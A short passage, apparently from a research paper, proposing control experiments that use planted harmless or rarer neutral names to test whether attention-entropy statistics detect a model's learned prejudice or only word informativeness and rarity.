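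Two more sets of detectors would test whether the attention statistics are specific to prejudice. In the first, the planted name would indicate a harmless category, such as posts about sport, with the same strengths of association as before. If attention changed in the same way, the statistics would measure how informative a name is, not whether the model has learned a prejudice. In the second, the name would stay neutral but become rarer. If its entropy then fell as much as it did with a strong association, we could not tell from a list of low-entropy words which ones reflected prejudice and which were just rare.
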